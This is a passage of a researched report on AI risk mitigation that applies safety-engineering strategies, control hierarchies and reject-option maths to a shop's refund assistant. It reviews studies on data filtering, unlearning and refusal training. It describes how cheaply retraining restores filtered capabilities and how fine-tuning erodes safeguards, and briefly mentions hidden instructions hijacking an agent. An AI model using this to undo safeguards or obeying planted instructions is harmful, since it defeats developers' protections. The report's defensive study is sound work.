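The paper also describes the 67% as an increase in coverage, which is right only if no action with a new label had a place in the old taxonomy. In that case, the old taxonomy would have covered 60% of the labels and the new one all of them, an increase of two thirds. But some of these actions probably did have a place. The new subcategory for restricting systems and features includes taking a service offline, while MIT's subcategory for incident response already included emergency shutdown. Similarly, restricting an AI system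 to low-risk sectors is now a "usage and access limitation", but MIT's access management already covered bans on high-stakes applications. When an old label and a more specific new one both fit, the model may well have assigned the new one.

A better test would label the same articles using only the original 23 subcategories and an option for "none of these". The share of actions labeled "none of these" would measure how much the old taxonomy leaves out. That share would probably be below 40%, though court orders and compensation would still account for much of it.

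### Is denial a mitigation?

The avoidance and denial category includes formal denials of responsibility, refusals to take content down, and replies that repeat a company's legal position. An intervention has to make harm less likely or less severe. Denying responsibility for a wrong refund does neither, and refusing to remove a harmful image leaves the harm in place. *When AI Fails, What Works?* describes such responses as aimed at limiting liability rather than reducing the underlying harm, so by that description they are not interventions.

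A loose definition of risk could allow the category to be included. Saeri and colleagues define an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence arising from AI, and a company might regard a lawsuit as an unfortunate occurrence. On that reading, a successful denial mitigates a risk, but it protects only the company, as insurance against lawsuits does.

Compensation is a less clear case. A payment does not undo an injury, but the prospect of paying may make other companies more careful. *When AI Fails, What Works?* reports that Air Canada had to pay a customer a refund worth US$482 after a chatbot incident and then suspended the chatbot. The suspension directly reduces the chance of another wrong answer, while the payment can do so only by influencing what companies decide.

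Denial belongs in a list of *responses*, meaning anything an organisation does after an incident, and it is common enough to be worth recording. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a case in which software for predicting sepsis made many more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer pointed out that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. A regulator studying accountability would want to count replies like this one, but a hospital looking for ways to reduce errors would not, and it could easily misread a taxonomy that lists denial alongside monitoring.

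### Why news reports rarely show what worked

If the shop's output classifier blocks a thousand dangerous answers and lets one through, the one it missed may become a news story in which the developer promises a better classifier. Journalists won't hear about the thousand it blocked. An incident collection would then record one failure and one promise to improve the classifier, but not how well the classifier had worked. Successes from filtering the training data would be even less visible, because nobody can observe the answer a model would have given if it had known more.

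This probably explains why the new categories cover withdrawing a product, suing its maker, compensating its victims and denying responsibility, which all happen after someone has noticed an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, which uses the same three collections, finds that they favour acute, legally visible and alarming events over harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. Lawsuits are easy to report on, which may partly explain a high count for legal action. The AIAAIC repository is also skewed by country, with the United States accounting for 46.9% of its incidents according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

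Mengesha and colleagues give an example of a safeguard that improved while the record got worse. They estimated how many chatbot conversations in the US involved someone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage such thoughts.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | about 4 million | about 12 million |
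| Conversations with a harmful response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

According to the estimates, harm per chatbot conversation fell, but total harm rose because many more people were using chatbots. A reader of the database alone would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous. Sorting its 12 entries could not have revealed such an improvement, which is visible only when harm is compared with the number of conversations. The estimates are rough, since they apply OpenAI's figures for its own products to every chatbot. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, they gave a weight of only 59% to the conclusion that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

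Even when an article describes a response, it rarely explains what changed. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Its editors had tagged official responses to 48 of them, but 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Only five were proactive statements from the developer or the organisation using the system, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its launch. In these statements, the organisations promised improvement but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

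Better evidence exists, mostly inside companies. The shop could use its own logs to count how often the refund tool had rejected a sum above £50, and so count harms that did not happen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, but that outsiders cannot analyse it while it stays internal. Publishing totals would help only partly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that companies which invest more in detection find more violations, so if a developer bans twice as many accounts this year, the number of abusers may have doubled or the developer may have looked harder. Telling these apart would require knowing the total number of attempts, including those nobody caught.

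Public investigations can also supply the missing information. Richards and colleagues cite a study of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. The study could identify 24 sources of risk, some of them organisational and cultural, because regulators had investigated the crash and published their reports. Most incidents in the AI databases have no such reports.

### What these categories can support

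A collection of 831 proposals is useful for finding measures one has overlooked. The shop's staff might think of filters and permissions but not of how a customer could appeal a refused refund, which the taxonomy lists under user rights. The incident categories are also a reminder that a court or regulator may order the shop to switch the assistant off, so staff should know how to serve customers without it.

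The other clear benefit is a common vocabulary. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page reports that Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, used the taxonomy to help organise a framework of more than 100 controls. This is evidence that people find the categories usable, but weaker evidence that the categories are right, because Ian Eisenberg, the Credo AI executive who vouches for them, is also the first author of one of the 13 source documents.

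The taxonomy is much less useful for choosing between interventions. Saeri and colleagues state that it does not evaluate effectiveness, cost or how interventions interact. Frequencies cannot substitute for that evaluation, since the July version singles out model alignment as fundamentally important against catastrophic risks although it has only nine items. The categories are numbered from 1 to 4, but the numbers do not express an order of preference. Governance comes first, but nothing in the method implies that a shop should set up a risk committee before it limits its refund tool.

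The categories also do not show which interventions depend on each other. Monitoring and incident response are separate subcategories, but a rollback plan is of little use if nobody notices the bad refunds. And if the shop's output filter and its live monitoring both rely on the same trained classifier, a disguised request that gets past one will get past the other. Under the taxonomy, they would count as two interventions in different categories, which makes the protection look more varied than it is.

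## Four engineering strategies: safe design, reserves, safe failure and procedure

The MIT taxonomy groups measures by topic, which gives little idea of how any of them makes a system safer. Safety engineers have a classification that starts from that question. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety engineering literature and sorted them into four strategies:

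- *Inherently safe design* excludes a hazard from the system instead of controlling it. An airship filled with helium has no hydrogen to catch fire.
- *Safety reserves* make a system stronger than its expected use requires. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load that engineers expect on it. A safety margin is an added amount instead of a multiple, such as the minimum distance between aircraft.
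- *Safe fail* means that the system stays safe when it fails to do its job. The dead man's handle on a train stops it if the driver falls asleep.
- *Procedural safeguards* lie outside the system's core function. Audits, training and warning signs are examples.

Most of these examples come from Hansson's essay *Safe Design* (2006) and from Varshney's *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), the paper that applied the four strategies to machine learning.

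### Hazards without a probability

Decision theorists use "risk" more narrowly than ISO/IEC do. In decision theory, people decide under *risk* when they know the probabilities of the outcomes, and under *uncertainty* when they don't know them or know them too vaguely. Hansson's examples are a roulette table (risk) and a choice between two dinner parties (uncertainty). Engineers face both. They may know how often a valve fails, but they can't put a meaningful number on how people will behave around a new machine. Some drivers have responded to better brakes by driving faster or braking later.

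Möller (2006), in the thesis *Safety and decision-making*, argues that risk reduction alone cannot account for common engineering principles, so safety must also include reducing uncertainty. Safety factors are good evidence for this. According to Hansson, engineers use them to compensate for heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. The first two could be described by probability distributions, although data on extreme values are scarce. The other three are mostly mistakes in the calculation or its assumptions, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

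Hansson also imagines a ship so unlikely to sink, according to a risk analysis, that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong.

Someone who puts a probability on everything could reach the same conclusion. Suppose the analysis gives a 1 in 100 million chance of sinking, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher. But the 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and it largely determines the answer. Hansson's position also has a weakness, because it doesn't tell the shipbuilder when to stop adding protection. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, treat the two approaches as complementary. They recommend probabilistic analysis for setting priorities,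 and safety factors for protecting against dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability.

Many of the dangers from language models are of that second kind. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, note that the standard calculation multiplies frequency by consequence for every possible bad event and adds up the results. This requires a complete list of events, which nobody has for a general-purpose assistant, and attackers adapt to defences. They recommend a catalogue of over 100 strategies from other fields that work without probabilities. In an earlier study, Shi and Gutfraind compared the catalogue with a deployed question-answering system that sometimes made things up, and judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. That figure doesn't measure how many errors the strategies prevented.

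### Safe design: from readable models to missing tools

Varshney wrote about models that make one kind of prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Developers train such a model to minimise its average error on past examples. This reduces risk in the narrow sense, but it doesn't address uncertainty about whether future cases will resemble past ones.

Varshney thought the four strategies mattered mainly for applications such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, where errors do serious harm and a model may see only a few cases. He considered it enough to minimise average error where errors do little harm and data is plentiful, as in choosing a news story for a web page. General-purpose assistants don't fit this division. For example, by Mengesha and colleagues' estimate, they have a very large number of conversations about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, where errors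 can do serious harm.

Varshney proposed making systems inherently safe by using models that people can read and leaving out features that do not cause the outcome. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) describes a model that researchers at IBM built to predict which employees would resign within six months. Because the model's rules were readable, the researchers could see that some predictions depended on contracts that required the staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. This pattern fitted the past data but would not hold in future.

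A readable model helps someone find a hazard but does not, strictly speaking, exclude it. The hazard goes away when they remove the feature. Varshney and Alemzadeh are stricter about interpreting a complex model after training, which they hold is not inherently safe design because the interpretation is not the rule the model uses to make predictions. By that standard, today's large language models do not qualify as inherently safe design, however useful research on their internals may be.

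Inherently safe design is still possible for a system built on such a model, but the designer has to exclude the hazard through the training data, which a later section covers, or through the tools around the model. If the shop's assistant has no refund tool, it cannot pay a wrong refund. The £50 limit is a partial version of this, because it prevents a wrong refund of £900 but not 1,000 wrong refunds of £49. Anyone who calls a design "inherently safe" therefore needs to name the hazard it excludes.

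### Reserves: preparing for the worst plausible data

A reserve in machine learning means choosing a model for the worst plausible conditions instead of the average ones. In the simplest form, the developer picks the model h that minimises

max over P in U of E_P[L(h(X), Y)]

Here U is the set of plausible data distributions, and L is the loss when the model predicts h(X) and the truth is Y. E_P is the average over data from distribution P.

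Varshney and Alemzadeh use a slightly different version that compares the model with the best one available. They write θ for the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) for the model's expected loss under them, and R\*(θ) for the lowest loss achievable if the conditions were known. The developer then minimises the largest value, across conditions, of either the difference R(h, θ) − R\*(θ), which corresponds to a safety margin, or the ratio R(h, θ) / R\*(θ), which corresponds to a safety factor.

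The two versions can favour different models. Suppose the shop is choosing a model to approve refund claims, and some months may bring a wave of fraud:

| | Error in an ordinary month | Error in a fraud wave | Worst error | Largest gap from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 12% | 12% | 2 points |
| Model B | 8% | 11% | 11% | 6 points |
| Best achievable | 2% | 10% | | |

The simple version selects model B, which makes four times as many errors as model A in ordinary months and does one percentage point better in a fraud wave. Varshney and Alemzadeh's version selects model A, whether it uses the gap or the ratio, and seems the better rule when one condition is hard for every model.

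They also treat fairness as a kind of reserve, for example by capping the risk of harm to a protected group at 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. In a project on loans for solar panels in rural India, using an applicant's surname improved accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the decisions less fair, because surnames there indicate religion and caste. Dropping the surname would not have been enough, since other features may correlate with it.

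All of these formulas need a set of plausible conditions, U. In 2016, these conditions included changes in how common each class is and errors in the labels. When the public can type anything into an assistant, attackers choose the conditions, and they will look for one the developer left out of U.

The reserve is often easier to build into a limit. If the shop could absorb a wrong refund of £200 and caps refunds at £50, it has a safety factor of 4 for any single refund, whatever caused the model's error. Gutfraind and Bier suggest leaving a margin when choosing training data, to lower the risk of copyright violations or of poisoning (someone planting harmful examples). A factor of 4 is much harder to define for help with a biological weapon, because nobody has a unit for measuring that help.

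### Safe failure: referring doubtful cases

Varshney's example of safe failure is the *reject option*, in which a model declines to make a prediction it is unsure of and a person usually decides instead. A rule that Chow published in 1970 determines when to do this. Let an error cost 1 and a referral cost d. If the model gives its top class a probability of p, then answering costs 1 − p on average. Referral is cheaper when d is less than 1 − p, so the model should refer the case when

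p < 1 − d

In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), d = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8. The model should answer whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so it does not need an exact value for p.

Suppose the model decides 1,000 refund claims. It is confident about 900 of them and gets 1% of those wrong, which is 9 errors. It is unsure about the other 100 and gets 30% of those wrong, which adds 30 errors, for a total of 39. If the shop instead sends those 100 claims to reviewers who err 5% of the time, the reviewers make 5 errors and the total falls to 14.

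The usual measures for such a policy are *coverage* and *selective risk*, which *GLiDE* (2026) defines for a model that makes fast decisions. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides alone, here 90%. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases, here 1%. A supplier that quotes the 1% leaves out the reviewers' mistakes, which bring the error rate of the whole process to 1.4%.

To apply Chow's rule, the shop must work out d. Say an error costs £50, a review costs £5, and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time. Then d is 5/50 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the threshold is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. Referring the doubtful claims cuts the total cost from £1,950 to £1,200. The cost can differ from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If an error costs only £10, the same review gives d = 0.55, and the model should refer the claim only when p is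 below 0.45.

Referral also takes time. A refund can usually wait until a reviewer is free, but Varshney and Alemzadeh write that when a system works on a scale of milliseconds, only something like a dead man's switch can help. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) give the example of automatic emergency braking, which has to act faster than a driver could. They argue that greater autonomy often makes it impossible to fall back on a responsible person, as traditional safety engineering did.

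### When the model's confidence is wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 claims under different assumptions:

| Situation | Model's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Referral with accurate confidence | 9 | 5 | 14 |
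| Half of the hard claims look easy, and 50 easy ones go to review instead | 23.5 | 5 | 28.5 |
| The model reports 95% confidence on the hard claims | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Confidence is unrelated to accuracy | 35.1 | 5 | 40.1 |
| Accurate confidence, but reviewers err on 30% of the hard claims | 9 | 30 | 39 |

In the fourth row, the model is overconfident. All the hard claims pass the 0.85 threshold, so the reviewers see none of them. If the model still gives the easy claims a higher number, say 99%, the shop can fix this by raising the threshold to 0.97, which would separate the two groups.

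The fifth row is worse because no threshold will fix it. The referred claims are effectively a random sample, and referring them adds about one error because the reviewers' error rate is 5% and the model's average is 3.9%.

Language models tend to be overconfident when they state their confidence in words. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) both cite evidence of this. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that sends doubtful cases first to a slower model and finally to a person. Instead of stated confidence, it uses the probabilities that the model assigns to a set of options. Its designers correct these probabilities and choose thresholds to meet a target error rate. This approach works when an agent chooses from a short list, such as "pay", "refuse" and "ask for a receipt". It is less clear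 what p should be for a long written answer, which has no single top class.

A developer can also test thresholds on cases with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold, then picks the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the bound below a target. This guarantees with high probability that the error rate stays below the target, but only if future questions resemble the test cases.

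Buyers should check which error rate a guarantee covers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* distinguishes the share of a model's answers that are wrong from the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. If a model answers only 10 of 1,000 questions and gets 9 wrong, its error rate is 90% on the first measure but 0.9% on the second.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *ambiguity*, where the model cannot determine the right answer from the features it has, from *novelty*, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. A classifier's confidence usually reflects how far a case lies from the boundary between two classes. Novel cases are a particular problem because, as Varshney points out, this distance means very little where there were no training examples to fix the boundary. In the IBM project, for example,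 an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion had no close match in the data. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose sending such rare cases to a person regardless of the model's confidence.

Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a novelty check can run separately from the model, so the model's overconfidence need not affect it. The shop could use one to catch unusual documents, such as a customer file with a hidden instruction, although an attacker will try to make the file look ordinary.

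Referral may also make the reviewers less accurate. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on medical AI, cites a 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. If something similar happens with refunds, the 5% error rate assumed for reviewers would be too low. The last row of the table shows where the benefit of referral disappears.

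### Procedure when the operator is anyone

The procedural safeguards in the 2016 papers are mostly for people who build or set up models. For example, software can guide a non-specialist through choosing training data, and open code and data let outsiders look for hazards. Someone chatting with the shop's assistant doesn't choose training data and probably won't read a manual. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, advises designers to assume that users will make errors, game the system and use it in unintended ways. Under that assumption, a procedure that depends on careful users is weak.

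Procedures for the organisation's own staff look more promising. Gutfraind and Bier recommend the safety culture of nuclear engineering and clinical medicine, where organisations train people to look for risks and question practices that seem hazardous. They think software developers give this culture too little attention because safety can look like an obstacle to building powerful software quickly.

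### Is a refusal a safe failure?

Whether a refusal is safe depends on what happens to the person who doesn't get an answer. When someone asks the assistant for help with a biological weapon, refusing is safe because it leaves the world as it was. Suppose instead that a toddler has just swallowed some paracetamol tablets, and a parent asks the pharmacy chatbot how much is dangerous. A refusal avoids stating a wrong dose, but it also delays the parent.

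A refusal also usually leaves nobody handling the case, whereas the reject option that Varshney described normally passes it to a human operator. The pharmacy chatbot would fail more safely if it told the parent to call emergency services and brought in the pharmacist. That reply is also suitable when the chatbot can't tell a worried parent from a poisoner, since it gives a poisoner nothing useful.

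The shop or pharmacy can add this second half itself. *GLiDE* separates *abstention*, an "I don't know" that the model learns in training, from *deferral*, which whoever uses the model applies afterwards at any threshold they choose. Refusal training resembles abstention, so the shop has little control over when the model refuses. But the shop can still defer answers that the model gives, and it can send refused requests to its staff.

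### Is stopping halfway a safe state?

The dead man's handle works because a stationary train is usually safe, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state. For surgical robots, Varshney and Alemzadeh list three ways to fail safely: continue without the robot, reschedule the operation, or restart the system. Rescheduling is easy before the first incision but may be impossible afterwards, so the safe option depends on how far the operation has gone.

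Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. Suppose an assistant is exchanging a customer's faulty heater, and has to cancel the old order, refund the payment and place a new order. If someone switches it off after the first step, the customer has no working heater and no order for one. If it stops after paying the refund but before recording it, it may pay again when it restarts.

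The shop can create safe stopping points by changing how the assistant works. It can put the steps that are easy to undo first, or group steps so that either all of them take effect or none do, as databases do with bank transfers. It can also keep a log that a person could use to finish the job. However, the NSF workshop still considered how to make a system degrade gracefully an open question, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

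An orderly stop lets the assistant finish the current group of steps before it halts. This works for maintenance, but it is unsafe if a hidden instruction has taken control of the assistant, because the next step may be harmful. The shop therefore also needs an immediate stop that cuts off every tool at once. This will leave some exchanges half finished. Staff can repair those in the morning, but they cannot recall a customer's file once the assistant has emailed it to a stranger.

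## Ranking interventions: from safe design down to warnings

Möller and Hansson's four strategies describe how a measure makes a system safer, but not which measure an organization with a limited budget should try first. Safety standards rank measures, and some AI researchers have adopted that ranking.

### The three-step method

ISO/IEC give designers three ways to reduce a risk, in order of priority:

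1. *Inherently safe design* removes the hazard, or reduces the risk, by changing the product itself.
2. *Guards and protective devices* deal with hazards that a design change cannot reasonably remove or make small enough. Designers may also have to add equipment such as an emergency stop.
3. *Information for users* covers the risk that remains.

The order reflects how likely each measure is to keep working. A protective feature built into the product will probably remain effective. Even a well-designed guard can fail, or someone can defeat it, and users may not follow instructions. ISO/IEC therefore do not let a manufacturer use a warning in place of a guard or a design change.

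The word "reasonably" presumably means designers can move down the list when a design change would ruin the product or cost far too much. ISO/IEC also warn that a measure against one risk should not create another intolerable risk. For example, blanket refusals by the pharmacy chatbot could create one in an emergency.

IEC 61508 includes the same three steps. The Bureau of Indian Standards document on AI and functional safety covers only the second step and offers no method for using AI in the other two.

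### The hierarchy of controls

The best-known workplace safety version has five levels and is the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The last column below applies it to the shop's refund assistant.

| Level | In a workplace | Against bad refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Give the assistant no refund tool |
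| Substitution | Replace solvent-based ink with plant-based ink | Let it issue only store credit, which staff can cancel |
| Engineering control | Ventilation, protective barriers | Make the refund tool reject sums above £50 |
| Administrative control | Training, job rotation, limits on who may enter | Have staff check a sample of refunds every day |
| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, respirators | No close equivalent |

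NIOSH prefers the top three levels because they work with little human involvement, while the bottom two need constant effort from workers and supervisors. Suppose a shop's customers make 1,000 requests a year for refunds above £50 that they are not owed. If staff catch 95% of these, the shop pays 50 of the requests. An automatic limit that fails once in a thousand requests lets one through, and an assistant with no refund tool pays none.

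According to NIOSH, elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process but the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. Filtering training data is an extreme case, because a developer who decides to do it after training has to retrain the model.

### What supports the order

ISO/IEC cite experience to justify their ranking, and NIOSH cites "general effectiveness". *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool* (Johnson, 2024) describes NIOSH's pyramid as one version of a flexible idea, and reports that warnings, procedures and protective equipment rank lowest for effectiveness and reliability. None of the three sources gives figures that compare the levels.

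The reasoning is still plausible, since a measure that depends on someone doing the right thing every day has more chances to fail. It supports using the order as a default for people who have no data on the particular measures they are considering. But the order ranks categories of measures, so a well-maintained guard may work better than a badly chosen substitute. NIOSH tells employers to compare a substitute's new risks with the old ones.

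The order also assumes that most people would rather be safe. Workers wear respirators because respirators protect them. ISO/IEC ask designers to consider foreseeable misuse, but they mean readily predictable behaviour, such as a child's. Someone who wants help with a weapon will ignore every warning, so warnings, the bottom step, give almost no protection against that hazard.

### The same order in EU law

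Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act applies a similar order to high-risk AI systems. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must add mitigation and control measures for the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also inform the organisations that deploy the system and, where appropriate, train them.

"Technically feasible" looks stricter than ISO/IEC's "reasonably" because it doesn't obviously allow arguments about cost. But the Act's first step includes development as well as design, so a provider could argue that refusal training already satisfies it.

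These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The shop's assistant is probably not high-risk in this sense. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and the Code of Practice for them sets no order of preference.

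### The argument for putting data first

Applied to AI models, the reasoning behind the three-step method goes like this:

1. Measures built into a product outlast guards and instructions.
2. Data-level measures, such as filtering the pretraining text, are built into the model.
3. So developers should try data-level measures first.

Ziosi and colleagues order mitigations from data to ecosystem for roughly this reason. But because filtering works so unevenly, they doubt that the order holds and question whether anyone can rank measures by expected effectiveness in advance.

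In the second premise, "built in" could mean either that a measure's effect is located in the model's weights or, more strongly, that the effect is hard to undo. The effect of refusal training is also located in the weights, so the first meaning gives no reason to prefer filtering the training data. The conclusion follows only if the effect of filtering is hard to undo. Several research teams have tested this by filtering a model's training data and then trying to teach it the removed material.

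### What happens when a model never reads the text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. Each model read 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strong version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the last phase of training and kept those it judged harmless, which roughly halved the removals in that phase. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

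The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest of the four options. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model cannot compare the options. The filtered models scored at about chance in that format, and they showed no measurable loss of unrelated knowledge.

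The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. They resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than models protected by the best techniques applied after pretraining. All the models were weak by current standards because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original questions.

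A filter that removes whole documents also discards their harmless text, and it can miss a dangerous passage in an ordinary document. Models can learn from such fragments, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but kept its knowledge of biology. Filtering had more effect on larger models, though even the largest one tested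 was small.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) had a less encouraging result in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data. In one test, the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins. However, retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and the computing cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model. Most of the filter's effect also came from a single family of viruses, so the average is a poor guide to its effect on other families.

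Developers can also do more than leave text out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that push the model away from predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with false biology to the training text, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

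*DETER* complicates any ranking that puts data interventions above model interventions. Its extra protection comes from changing the training process, yet it lasts longer than the protection from data filtering alone. Durability seems to depend more on whether the model ever acquires the capability than on whether the developer edits data or parameters.

In practice, developers' filtering may be more modest than in these experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, lists filters for duplicates, personal data and explicit content, and leaves detection of individual harms to future work. A developer that says it filters its pretraining data for safety may therefore not be removing material about weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that the leading developers who mentioned such filtering did not say precisely what they had removed, or how much.

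### How long each measure lasts

Unlearning and refusal training start from a model that already has the capability they target. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses what the model can do without removing it. Unlearning is similarly fragile, because even harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task can bring suppressed information back, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025).

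| Measure | Is the capability still in the model? | Deliberate retraining | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dangerous text supplied in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Mostly absent | Holds longest of the three | No change in O'Brien and colleagues' test | No protection |
| Unlearning | Suppressed | Usually fails quickly | Can wear off | Some methods help |
| Refusal training | Present | Usually fails quickly | Can wear off | The model may still refuse |

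Filtering's lead is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps of retraining can probably run several thousand. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing, if the attacker already has suitable text and the skill to use it. Getting the text may be the main obstacle. The datasets and questions behind O'Brien and colleagues' tests cost over $200,000 to create, and the team thinks that collecting good material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Getting the text is much easier if the missing data is already in an accessible database.

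So the second premise holds well for accidents but only partly for attackers. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out, while other models quickly lost the protection added after pretraining. ISO/IEC have this kind of durability in mind. A helium airship is inherently safe in the same limited sense, since its owner could refill it with hydrogen.

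### When the dangerous capability is the useful one

Knowledge of how viruses spread helps people make vaccines as well as weapons. Rathi and Radford's use of medicine as a stand-in shows how filtering can make a model less useful, because the pharmacy could not use a model without medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much text rather than too little, and they accept that this may have changed their models in ways that standard tests do not detect.

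One reply is to give the knowledge only to trusted users. A developer that hosts its model could train it on filtered text and keep the sensitive material in a separate database, which the model may consult only for those users. *Beyond Data Filtering* instead explores a training technique that confines certain knowledge to a chosen subset of the parameters, which the developer can later delete. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this can produce two models, a full one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The technique may also handle unlabelled dangerous text better than filtering does, and *Beyond Data Filtering* describes labelling at scale as the main difficulty for filters.

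Both replies depend on controlling who gets which version, so they fail if the developer publishes the full model or someone steals it. They also do little for the shop, whose assistant must be able to pay refunds to do its job.

### Tendencies, and knowledge supplied in use

Filtering is weak against tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which developers filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text and then gave the models safety training. The resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Maini's models themselves and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones.

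They tentatively suggest that a filter can remove most sources of a scientific fact because the fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, but that a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise information and can emerge from many kinds of text. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent bad refunds, because no particular set of documents teaches a model to overpay customers. A model that had read nothing about fraud might also be worse at recognising it.

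Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. This suggests that, at least in medicine, a model doesn't need to know a subject well to refuse questions about it, so a developer may be able to use both filtering and refusal training without one weakening the other.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when a user supplies the knowledge that the filtered models lack. With the help of another model, they wrote 1,000 questions, each easy to answer for someone who has read the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, an unlearning technique that disrupts a model's processing of a chosen topic, prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood the combination of retraining and supplied text.

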